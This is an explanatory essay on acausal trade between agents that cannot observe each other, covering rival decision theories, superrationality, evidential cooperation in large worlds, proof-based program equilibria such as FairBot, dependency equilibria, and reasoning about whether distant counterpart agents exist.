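# Acausal trade between agents with different preferences and no evidence of each other

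## What does it mean to trade with an agent you have no evidence of?

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents that cannot affect or observe each other. Each agent predicts what the other would want and how it would choose, then does something the other would value, expecting the other to do the same. Neither needs any direct sign that the other exists. The subject belongs to decision theory and game theory. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* classes it as speculative, which is fair because agents that cannot observe each other could never confirm that an exchange took place.

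In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) pictured the situation as a set of rooms, each with some probability of containing an agent. Each agent has its own utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and it can act only inside its own room. It may accept a lower score on its own utility function to raise another agent's score. The agents never meet, and each may be unsure which others exist and what they want. An agent's counterpart is the possible agent it considers trading with.

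### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Ordinary trade can involve a simple form of this difficulty. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide separately whether to give their cap to the other. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* and has the structure of that game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The amounts in the table are from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

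| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3, the other gets $3 | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, the other gets $0 | You get $1, the other gets $1 |

The players choose once, without communicating. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 instead of $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 instead of nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does, and game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would have got by cooperating.

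In Newcomb's problem, a single agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box. She put the million in it if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike has the same form. Each player either defects and gets an extra thousand, or cooperates and in effect puts a million in the other's box.

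Decision theories differ over what an agent should do here, because they differ over what it means to compare two options.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't change whether the million is in the box, so the agent takes both boxes and ends up $1,000 richer than if it had taken only that one. The same reasoning leads the agent to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of itself.

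Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the payoff you would expect on learning that you had done it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent who takes both can expect $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on how strongly the two players' choices are correlated. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, whichever choice you make, your expected payoff is 3*r* from cooperating and 5 − 4*r* from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

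Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, though neither influences the other. On this view, a good predictor in Newcomb's problem computes something like the agent's own decision function, so the agent should reason as if it were fixing both results, and it takes one box. The theory treats a merely statistical link differently. In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A standard evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but a functional decision theorist smokes because the lesion does not compute anything about her choice.

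Updateless decision theory goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one with the best policy, as judged by the agent's prior beliefs, where a policy is a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. For example, suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only to agents who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. An agent that reasons from what it now sees already knows what the boxes contain, so it takes both. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find a million in front of them. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes even here, while granting that most people who do so get only $1,000.

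Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is correct, and the answer bears directly on acausal trade. An agent that follows standard causal decision theory sees no reason to give anything to someone who cannot respond. Under other theories, an agent may have a reason to do so if the two agents' choices are correlated in the right way.

### From superrational players to similar agents

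Hofstadter argued for cooperation without any predictor. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and offered each of them a one-round prisoner's dilemma against all nineteen others, with the payoffs in the table. If everybody cooperated, each would get $57; if everybody defected, each would get $19. He reasoned that every rational thinker must accept a valid argument, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 must both get 39. So if all twenty players were rational, they would all make the same choice, and they would each get more if that choice was to cooperate. He called reasoners superrational if they rely on each other's rationality, on each other's reliance on it, and so on without end. Superrationality means choosing on the assumption that others who reason as you do will make the same choice.

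Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his friends defected, earning $43 each, and only six cooperated, earning $15 each. Some of the cooperators had motives other than superrationality. One, for example, did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result is evidence against superrationality as a description of how clever people behave, but Hofstadter's claim was about ideal reasoners. He later wished his letter had stressed how rational the other players were.

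The same column contains a prize game in which the answer is less obvious. A trillionaire offers twenty people a single billion-dollar prize, and none of them may find out who the others are. The prize goes to a player who sends a telegram, but only if no one else sends one. Twenty players who reason alike will get nothing if they all send a telegram or all stay silent, but they can share a rule that involves chance. If each sends a telegram with probability *p*, exactly one arrives with probability 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is largest when *p* is 1/20. So each player rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The group then has about a 38% chance of producing a winner, and each player has a chance of a little under 2%.

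A player whose roll comes up wrong will be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since a player who sends none cannot win. Hofstadter replied that anyone who would give in to that temptation never decided to follow the die. The rule that matters is the one a player actually follows, even after a losing roll.

Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gave a more general account of why it can make sense to act for the sake of something one cannot cause. In his example, the universe is deterministic, and he wants its state a billion years ago to have been one from which the laws of physics lead to his right hand being up now. He need only raise his hand. If he does, the past had that property, even though he has changed nothing in it. He then applied the same "would be if" relation to a prisoner's dilemma that pays $99 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual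 defection and $100 to a lone defector. If both players are competent enough to find the correct answer, and that answer is to cooperate, then a player who cooperates has an opponent who cooperates too.

Drescher also loosened the symmetry by arguing that the person you help need not be the person who helps you. Your decision whether to help one stranger can mirror another stranger's decision whether to help you, even if your benefactor never hears of it, and even if you already know that you have been helped. He acknowledged that the argument assumes perfectly rational people who know each other to be so, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of people with limited rationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) later extended superrational thinking to games in which the players' positions are not symmetric.

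### Agents that differ and may not exist

Hofstadter's and Drescher's players all know that another player exists. The LessWrong wiki article *Acausal trade* (2012), by Joshua Fox and others, drops both that assumption and the assumption that the players are similar. The two agents need not want the same things, and each may only assign some probability to there being a counterpart somewhere with a certain utility function and a disposition to trade. They also lack the reputation, retaliation and outside enforcement that keep ordinary traders honest.

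The article illustrates this with two agents, T and S. Time is the most valuable resource for T, and space is the most valuable for S. Each might be in a world with plenty of time or one with plenty of space. In a space-rich world, T can do little for itself but a great deal for S. In a time-rich world, S can do little for itself but a great deal for T. The article treats both agents as bare algorithms with unlimited computing power, and considers which program would score highest by T's utility function across all the worlds in which it might run.

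Here is the comparison with invented numbers. Each agent's world is time-rich or space-rich with probability 1/2, independently of the other's. An agent can produce 10 units for the utility function that its world suits, or 1 unit for the other one. T values a unit produced for it in S's world as much as one it produces itself. If S exists with probability *q*, T's expected score is as follows.

| | Each agent serves only itself | Both serve whichever utility their world suits |
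|---|---|---|
| T is in a time-rich world | 10 | 10 + 5*q* |
| T is in a space-rich world | 1 | 0 + 5*q* |
| Average over both | 5.5 | 5 + 5*q* |

The 5*q* is what T can expect from S, which is 10 units times the 1/2 chance that S's world is time-rich times the chance *q* that S exists. Trade beats going alone when 5 + 5*q* is more than 5.5, that is, when *q* exceeds 0.1. Trade raises T's expected score from 5.5 to 10 if S certainly exists, but only to 6.5 if *q* is 0.3. S makes the same calculation with its own estimate of the chance that T exists, which must also exceed 0.1.

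The threshold depends on T judging the policy as a whole. In a time-rich world T gives up nothing by following the policy, since it would have worked for itself anyway. In a space-rich world T must choose between a certain 1 unit and an expected 5*q*, so the gift is the better choice only when *q* is above 0.2. If *q* is 0.15, T would accept the policy in advance but regret it on discovering that it was in a space-rich world. An updateless agent would still make the gift.

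The calculation also depends on S reciprocating, which still needs to be justified. If T serves S in space-rich worlds and S serves only itself, T gets 5, less than the 5.5 it would get alone. If S serves T while T keeps everything for itself, T gets 5.5 + 5*q*, more than it gets from an honest exchange. With *q* at 1, T gets 10.5 for exploiting S, 10 for mutual giving, 5.5 for mutual refusal and 5 for giving to an S that keeps everything. T therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma in which the players want different things and neither can be sure the other exists.

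Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds the same structure among many agents. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is cooperation with distant agents based on similar reasoning rather than detailed simulation. Treutlein supposes a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of civilisations beyond each other's reach, some with agents who reason much as humans do but pursue other goals. These agents cannot talk or enforce an agreement, so they face a collective prisoner's dilemma. They also have a source of gains that the example of T and S lacks, because work towards a goal often has diminishing returns. An agent that has already done the easy things for its own goal at home may get little from further effort, while the same effort could do a lot for someone else's goal.

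### What a trade requires

The example of T and S works only because several things are true of it:

- Each agent cares about outcomes in places it cannot reach. S pays T by producing something in S's world, and the payment is worth nothing unless T's utility function counts it.
- Each agent sees some chance that a suitable counterpart exists. The LessWrong contributors point out that people hold beliefs of this sort all the time: without knowing any particular stranger, a person knows that there are others with similar goals and constraints.
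- The choices are linked, so that T's giving goes together with S's giving. If S would keep everything and T is able to predict as much, neither gives.
- Each has something worth offering. As in ordinary commerce, the weaker side must be able to do something that repays the stronger side's trouble.

The last of these requires that the agents differ and that both have some power. Treutlein groups agents into types, whose members share the same values, resources and situation. An agent that is certain everyone else is of its own type has nobody to trade with, because the others are already doing what it wants.

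Many people find caring about unreachable places the oddest item on the list, because the agent will never visit or hear from such a place, and it may not exist. The LessWrong contributors answer with examples from common experience. People care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries, and wish that people long dead had not suffered. Someone may be upset to read that a valuable artefact has been destroyed, even while reading other reports that it never existed. People even grow attached to fictional characters.

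A reader who feels sad about a character in a novel gives up nothing, so the sadness is weak evidence of what the reader would give up. A parent who pays for life insurance is a better example. The parent spends money on an outcome they will never observe, and nobody finds this confused, because the parent wants the children to be provided for. Wanting something to be true is different from wanting to find out that it is true. Such preferences are therefore possible, but the objection still applies to any agent whose utility function covers only its own experience or its own surroundings. If T cared only about time in its own world, S's help would add nothing, and T would have no reason to move from 5.5 to 5.

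### How complete the separation is

Writers sometimes assume different degrees of separation between the agents. Armstrong's later post *"Fully" acausal trade* describes a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, who is either in the next room or in the next universe. In both cases, neither copy can influence the other's choice, but only copies in neighbouring rooms will deal with each other afterwards. Armstrong had devised a way of breaking acausal trade that works between universes but not between rooms, so he proposed the term "fully" acausal trade for cases with no later interaction.

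One reader replied that expected future dealings are the main consideration in the next-room case, so it is mostly causal. Another thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases and only the circumstances differed. The first point matters more for anyone looking for evidence of acausal reasoning. A player who expects to meet the other on the way out has an ordinary causal motive to cooperate, so we can infer little from cooperation between neighbouring rooms about what the same player would do for someone in another universe.

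Separation can also be one-way. The LessWrong contributors mention the case in which one agent lives in the other's future. The earlier agent's actions can affect the later one, which may or may not find a gift waiting before it decides whether to do its part. The later agent cannot affect the earlier one, so the earlier agent has only its prediction to go on. If the later agent finds a gift, its position resembles that of someone looking at a million dollars in a transparent box. The benefit is already there, and doing its part would mean giving something up without changing what has happened. However, the later agent does have evidence, since it can know that the earlier agent existed and see what it did.

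Two agents are causally disconnected when nothing either of them does can affect or inform the other. The standard examples are civilisations so far apart that not even a signal travelling at the speed of light could pass between them, and agents in separate branches of the multiverse that some physicists think quantum mechanics implies. If T and S are causally disconnected, T will never find out whether S exists or whether it kept its side of the exchange, so T has to estimate both before giving anything up.

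## Why would an unseen agent's choice depend on yours?

Suppose that S exists and T is deciding whether to give. Nothing T does can causally affect whether S gives. Giving lowers T's score by half a unit either way, from 10.5 to 10 if S gives and from 5.5 to 5 if S doesn't. So T seems to have no reason to give.

This argument holds S's choice fixed while T's choice varies. Let *g* be the probability that S gives if T gives, and *k* the probability that S gives if T keeps everything. T can expect 5 + 5*g* from giving and 5.5 + 5*k* from keeping, so giving is better when *g* − *k* exceeds 0.1. If S exists only with probability *q*, then *q*(*g* − *k*) must exceed 0.1. If S would give 95% of the time whatever T did, *g* and *k* would be equal, so T should keep everything. T therefore needs a reason to think that S is more likely to give if T gives. The main candidates are that the agents reason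 alike, that each can predict the other, and that each chooses a policy before it learns its own situation.

### Similar reasoning

Oesterheld (2017) adapts Hofstadter's game in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Each of twenty players can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $43. If the players are exact copies who decide deterministically in identical circumstances, they must all make the same choice, so they all get either $38 or $5. A near-copy with a trivial difference, such as being better at basketball or having a letter in another typeface, will almost certainly make the same choice.

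The link weakens as the players become less alike, but a weak link can be enough. If your cooperation raises each of the other nineteen players' chance of cooperating by *d*, your expected gain is $38 × *d* and you give up $5, so *d* must exceed about 13%. With 10,000 other players, it need only exceed 0.025%. Oesterheld relies on such large numbers. He doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough for the argument to work, and says he would not treat his own reply to such a letter as near-conclusive evidence of how everyone else will reply. In a vast universe, though, a billion agents might remain even if 99.99% have no correlation with us. If our cooperation raises each remaining agent's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

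Copies mostly want the same things, so a trade needs agents that reason alike but have different goals. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can do one more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who also value things like art and science. Another agent cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world already has most of what could interest her, but it also contains a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. The two would help each other in quite different ways, but each has to decide whether to serve other agents' goals when those agents would gain far more than she would lose. Oesterheld expects agents with different goals to decide this alike because agents can use the same method of making decisions, such as evidential decision theory, whatever their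 goals are.

A player named Dennis might prefer a different rule, "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the others have no reason to favour him. If he exempts himself because that suits him, he should expect a player named Dana to exempt herself for a similar reason. According to Oesterheld, your act is evidence only about what agents who respond to the reasons you acted on will do. Someone who cooperates because of superrationality therefore learns nothing about what people who dismiss superrationality will do. Oesterheld offers no general method for working out how two agents' decisions correlate, and suspects that there is no simple one.

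Correlation with agents who share your goals works against cooperation. In an example from Treutlein, there are two types of agent, and each agent can produce either 2 units for each type, or 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other. Any other agent is equally likely to be of either type, and agents of the same type always act alike. With only one other agent, you can expect at most 4 units from cooperating and at least 4.5 from defecting, so defecting is better even if the two types' choices match perfectly. With ten others and perfect matching, you can expect 22 units from cooperating and 18 from defecting.

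Cooperating can leave you worse off if the other type's choices depend less on yours than your own type's do. Suppose there are 1,000 others, half of each type, and your cooperation makes agents of your own type 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate and agents of the other type 2 points more likely. You gain 20 units from the other type (500 × 0.02 × 2). You lose 50 because agents of your own type do less for your shared goal (500 × 0.1 × 1), and 1 more through your own choice. Cooperation benefits you only if the other type becomes at least 5.1 points more likely to cooperate, a little over half the figure for your own type. Adding more agents hardly helps, because it multiplies the gain and the loss alike. Oesterheld's ten million extra cooperators are therefore a reason to cooperate only if enough of them want something different from you. An agent would face this problem if it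 were fairly sure that others of its own type are superrational but doubted that agents of other types are, a possibility Treutlein mentions.

Some correlations might be negative, so that your cooperation would make it less likely that certain agents cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this is implausible as a general pattern. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would presumably raise your estimate of how many others do. The correlations also can't all be negative. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always make the same choice.

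Knowing the other players' choices can remove the link between their choices and yours. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting how people answer Hofstadter's letters. As you post your reply, he tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You can now expect $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, and your choice gives you almost no further evidence about theirs. The worker gives the other players similar news, they reason in the same way, and nearly everyone defects. T can't observe S, so it can't receive a report of what S has done, but a confident general theory of how such agents behave would weaken the link in much the same way.

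### Prediction by simulation or proof

The choices of agents that reason differently might still depend on each other if each agent could predict the other. Game theorists have studied this with players who submit computer programs to play for them. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, each program can read the other before it acts, and a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge give the example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's table, two players who submit this program get $3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most $1, because the other player's program then defects.

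Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and object that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots that differed only in how they were encoded would defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see how it responds, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation has to contain another one and neither program ever finishes.

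The alternative of Barasz and colleagues is a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Provided that these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. What two FairBots do to each other is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. It holds that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

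1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. If A is provable, the second cooperates, so B is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from how the two programs work.
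4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can then prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use certain different systems of axioms. FairBot's rule also doesn't mention what its opponent wants, so the same argument applies to programs with different goals.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. This is consistent with part of the opening objection, that there is no reason to return a favour that an agent will do anyway. An agent has to make its own cooperation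 conditional to get PrudentBot to cooperate.

These results all require each program to have the other's source code, which T and S don't have. T could write down programs that S might be running and prove things about them, but T learns about S from such a proof only if S runs one of those programs. S must also have made a good enough guess about T. FairBot's protection against exploitation also disappears, because T may give based on a proof about a program that S isn't running.

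Some invented numbers show how much weaker the link becomes. Suppose that half of all possible S's give only if they predict that T gives, and that their predictions are right 80% of the time. The other half ignore T. T's giving then raises the chance that S gives by 0.3, which is half of the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. If S certainly exists, this increase is well above the required 0.1. If S exists with probability 0.3, the increase is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is below 0.1, so T should keep everything.

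### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless choice also affects the link between your choice and another agent's. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Oesterheld discusses, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000 only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once you see tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

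The same reasoning applies to the postal worker's news. If all the players had committed to cooperating whatever he said, his news would have been different. Oesterheld argues that an agent who foresees such situations should decide in advance to be updateless about whatever it learns later. He considers the arguments for extending this to an agent who had never thought about the matter beforehand less well established.

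An updateless policy can stop an existing link between T's choice and S's from failing when T learns something inconvenient, such as that its own world is rich in space and making the gift will therefore mean giving up a lot. The policy does not create the link by itself. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor supplies it. If S neither resembles T nor predicts it, T's choice of policy provides no evidence about S's, however early T makes it.

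### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually look for Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others' strategies. This definition treats the players' choices as independent and allows only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) still requires each player to do as well as possible but drops the independence assumption. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action with positive probability is best for the player taking it, given what it indicates about the others' actions. The probabilities represent beliefs, not random choices by the players.

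In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players, Ann and Bob, get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. One of the dependency equilibria is this joint belief:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Ann defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, there is a 3/4 chance that Bob does too, so her expected payoff is 2 × 3/4, or 1.5. If she defects, there is only a 1/4 chance that Bob cooperates, so her expected payoff is 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4, which is also 1.5. Neither action is better, and the same is true for Bob. Spohn gives a family of such beliefs. In another example, the probability of mutual cooperation is 0.855, that of mutual defection is 0.055, and each of the mixed outcomes has probability 0.045. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 1.9.

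At the end of this family, both players are certain to cooperate, and each gets 2. Ann's defection then has probability zero, so the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is undefined. To handle this, Spohn considers beliefs that approach certainty. For instance, the players might both defect with some tiny probability and otherwise both cooperate. However small that probability is, Ann can expect 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. Mutual cooperation therefore counts as a dependency equilibrium.

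Treutlein extends the concept to players who are unsure of each other's types. Their ordinary equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type does its best given its beliefs about the other types and their strategies, again treating the choices as independent. In his model, utility is additive, meaning it is the sum of separate contributions from each place or agent. The only Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then essentially for every agent to serve only its own goals.

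Treutlein then proves a folk theorem, a result that admits a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria. He shows that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it assigns each type a definite action and leaves every type at least as well off as in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Spohn had proved this for two players who know each other's payoffs. The proof constructs a belief that puts nearly all the probability on everyone following the plan and a little on everyone playing the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Under this belief, a player's departure from the plan indicates that the others are playing the Bayesian Nash equilibrium too. The departing player can then get no more than that equilibrium offers, and the plan offers at least as much.

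If S is certain to exist, the theorem allows full mutual giving between T and S, which is worth 10 to each. It also allows a lopsided arrangement in which T gives everything in space-rich worlds, while S devotes only a tenth of its resources to T in time-rich ones. T then scores 5.5, the same as it would get alone, and S scores 10.45. The reverse is also an equilibrium, as is mutual refusal.

A single game can have infinitely many dependency equilibria. In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) find that a prisoner's dilemma has curves of equilibria, one of which runs from certain mutual cooperation to certain mutual defection. For a typical game with three players and two actions each, the equations defining the equilibria with no zero probabilities have a four-dimensional set of solutions. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) examines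 a narrower concept that allows only the dependencies specified by a graph of the players. Agents who want to trade still need a way to settle on one outcome, which is a problem for bargaining theory.

The folk theorem also assumes this dependence. Treutlein proves that if the players' actions are independent throughout, the only dependency equilibria are the Bayesian Nash equilibria, so even superrational players would then pursue only their own preferences. He also assumes that all the players share one belief about how everyone acts. He calls this too restrictive unless something produces the shared belief, such as repeated dealings or mutual simulation. T and S have no repeated dealings, and they can simulate each other only as well as they can guess what the other is like.

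### Defecting at the last moment

T might decide to give, conclude that S will do the same, and then keep everything after all. Hofstadter considered a similar temptation in his prize game and replied that a player who gives in to it was never following the rule, and the same reply can be made here. If S resembles T, any thought that changes T's mind is likely to change S's mind too. If S predicts T, a good prediction covers what T finally does. FairBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent's actual output is to cooperate, so a program that plans to cooperate and then defects counts as a defector.

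An agent might try to rebuild itself to do the opposite of what the others do, hoping to defect while they cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this doesn't help. If the agent's decisions aren't correlated with theirs, it can defect without rebuilding itself. If they are correlated, its decision to rebuild itself is evidence that the others are doing the same.

Spohn nevertheless allows that players are free to break the dependence between their choices, and says that they defect if they do. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain the difference in a later paper with the same main title, *Dependency Equilibria*, by comparing the dependency equilibrium with Robert Aumann's older concept, the correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. Each player then considers doing something else while the others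 do as they were told, which breaks the dependence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting. In a dependency equilibrium, the player optimises without breaking the dependence, comparing cooperating and defecting by what each would indicate about the others.

Neither comparison shows that a particular agent cannot break away. T could gain from a late change of mind if it had by then become different, in some way that matters, from the agent that S resembles or predicts. New information could cause such a difference. Treutlein models the cooperation as a single decision and assumes that agents can commit to it and will not revise it as they learn more about their circumstances. He considers this plausible if the agents can really bind themselves, or if they never learn enough to change their assessment. The assumption is strong for T, because T will find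 out whether its own world is rich in time or in space.

### Circular beliefs

To estimate *g* and *k*, T has to work out how S would respond to an agent like T. S's response depends on what it concludes about T, but T hasn't decided what to do yet. Treutlein therefore thinks that an agent can't cleanly separate forming beliefs about the others from choosing the best action. It has to make some choices while it forms the beliefs. For example, if T commits to responding to S in a certain way, that may change what T should expect of S. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this problem with his scepticism about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

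FairBot shows that this kind of circular dependence can still have a definite outcome. Each copy's action depends on what it can prove about the other's, and Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. They cooperate because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation. By the same theorem, a program that defected if and only if it could prove that its opponent defects would defect against its own copy. The outcome therefore depends on how the agents work, which T and S would have to guess about each other.

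The circularity is also why Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. ECL relies on similarity, but similar agents are not identical, so T has to infer what a somewhat different process would decide in a somewhat different situation, while that process tries to infer the same thing about T. Agents that simulate each other have much the same problem. Treutlein treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which similarity replaces simulation. In practice, though, he thinks humans might be able to take part in ECL, while trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

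### The causal decision theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this and still refuse to give. She can agree that T's giving would be good news about S, and that *g* is higher than *k*. She denies that good news is a reason to act, because giving doesn't cause what it indicates. Whatever S does, T is half a unit better off keeping everything. Her position is common among philosophers. Oesterheld, who disagrees with it, cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and only about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

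Causal decision theory does recommend cooperation in some related cases. Oesterheld describes a player who learns that a powerful being will copy her tonight and make her play the donation game against her copies tomorrow, for a thousand times the usual stakes. If she can bind herself today to cooperate, she causes all the copies to cooperate too, and gets $38,000 instead of $5,000. This works because the copies do not exist yet. It would not affect agents who resemble her for some other reason, such as civilisations that arose independently in distant parts of the universe. Oesterheld thinks a weaker form of cooperation would still follow if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

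Spohn and colleagues set out and reject a causal argument against the correlation itself. Causal theorists model a choice as an intervention, which has no causes inside the model, so two choices can't have a common cause. If neither choice affects the other either, the argument goes, the players should regard them as independent, and expecting a correlation looks like magical thinking. Spohn and colleagues answer that people's beliefs and desires cause their choices, and that the players' beliefs and desires may have influenced each other in the past. The two prisoners in the original story had a long criminal career together before the police separated them, so they can reasonably expect their choices to match without believing that either choice affects the other.

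Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1978, as he mentions in another paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, before he came to this view. He wanted to show that cooperation could be rational without giving up a causal account of action. But T and S lack the shared history that his prisoners have. Treutlein notes that ECL requires dependence between agents who have never interacted. He suggests that the dependence might be logical, in which case it would need no common cause, or that the similarity of the agents' reasoning and situations might count as an abstract common cause. A causal decision theorist could accept either description and still keep the half unit, since neither makes S's gift an effect of T's.

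## How can an agent work out who exists and what they want?

T has no evidence of S in particular, so it must reason from what it knows about the universe and minds in general. It can ask four questions: whether S exists, what S values, whether S can and would trade, and whether S expects an agent like T. Each question matters only if the answers to the earlier ones are favourable, so T multiplies the probabilities.

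Suppose T gives S a 90% chance of existing. If S exists, T has a 60% chance of having guessed its values correctly. An S with those values has a 50% chance of being able and willing to trade. If it is, there is a 30% chance that it considers agents like T likely enough to be worth helping. The chance that all four conditions hold is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 8%. If S's giving depends on T's only when they all hold, this is just short of the 10% that makes giving worthwhile for T. Without the last condition, the chance would be 27%.

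### Do other agents exist?

The best reason to think such agents exist is the probable size of the universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each star has a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing a certain kind of civilisation. With 10²² stars, the chance that such a civilisation exists is about one in 100 million. With 10³² stars, we should expect about a hundred, and at least one is practically certain to exist. In a large enough universe, even very improbable kinds of agent exist somewhere. The probability that a given kind exists therefore depends mainly on how likely the universe is to be that large.

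We can't see how far the universe extends, because light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach us. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post about Oesterheld's paper, argues that it would be an uncanny coincidence if the part we can observe were all there is. (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is an older name for ECL.) Oesterheld lists several unconfirmed theories, any one of which would mean that enough agents exist. One is that the universe is spatially infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Another is that the universe repeatedly expands and collapses, so civilisations could arise in different cycles. Eternal inflation implies many universes with different physical constants. The last is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and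 50% of physicists accepted in the tentative polls that Oesterheld cites.

LessWrong's wiki article gives a different reason. More intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligence might conclude that other superintelligences tend to arise too. This is a reason to expect agents with goals to become more intelligent, but it doesn't show how often such agents arise. Our own existence is weak evidence about that, because we would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets were. We have found no life elsewhere in the observable universe. The argument from usefulness therefore gives little reason to expect other superintelligences unless the universe is also large.

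Oesterheld also gives a practical reason to act as if the universe is large. Even if you think there is only a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, your decision matters much more in the case where they do, because many other agents' choices are then correlated with yours. But someone who cares about average welfare could have the most influence in a very small universe, and so might have reason to act as if it were small.

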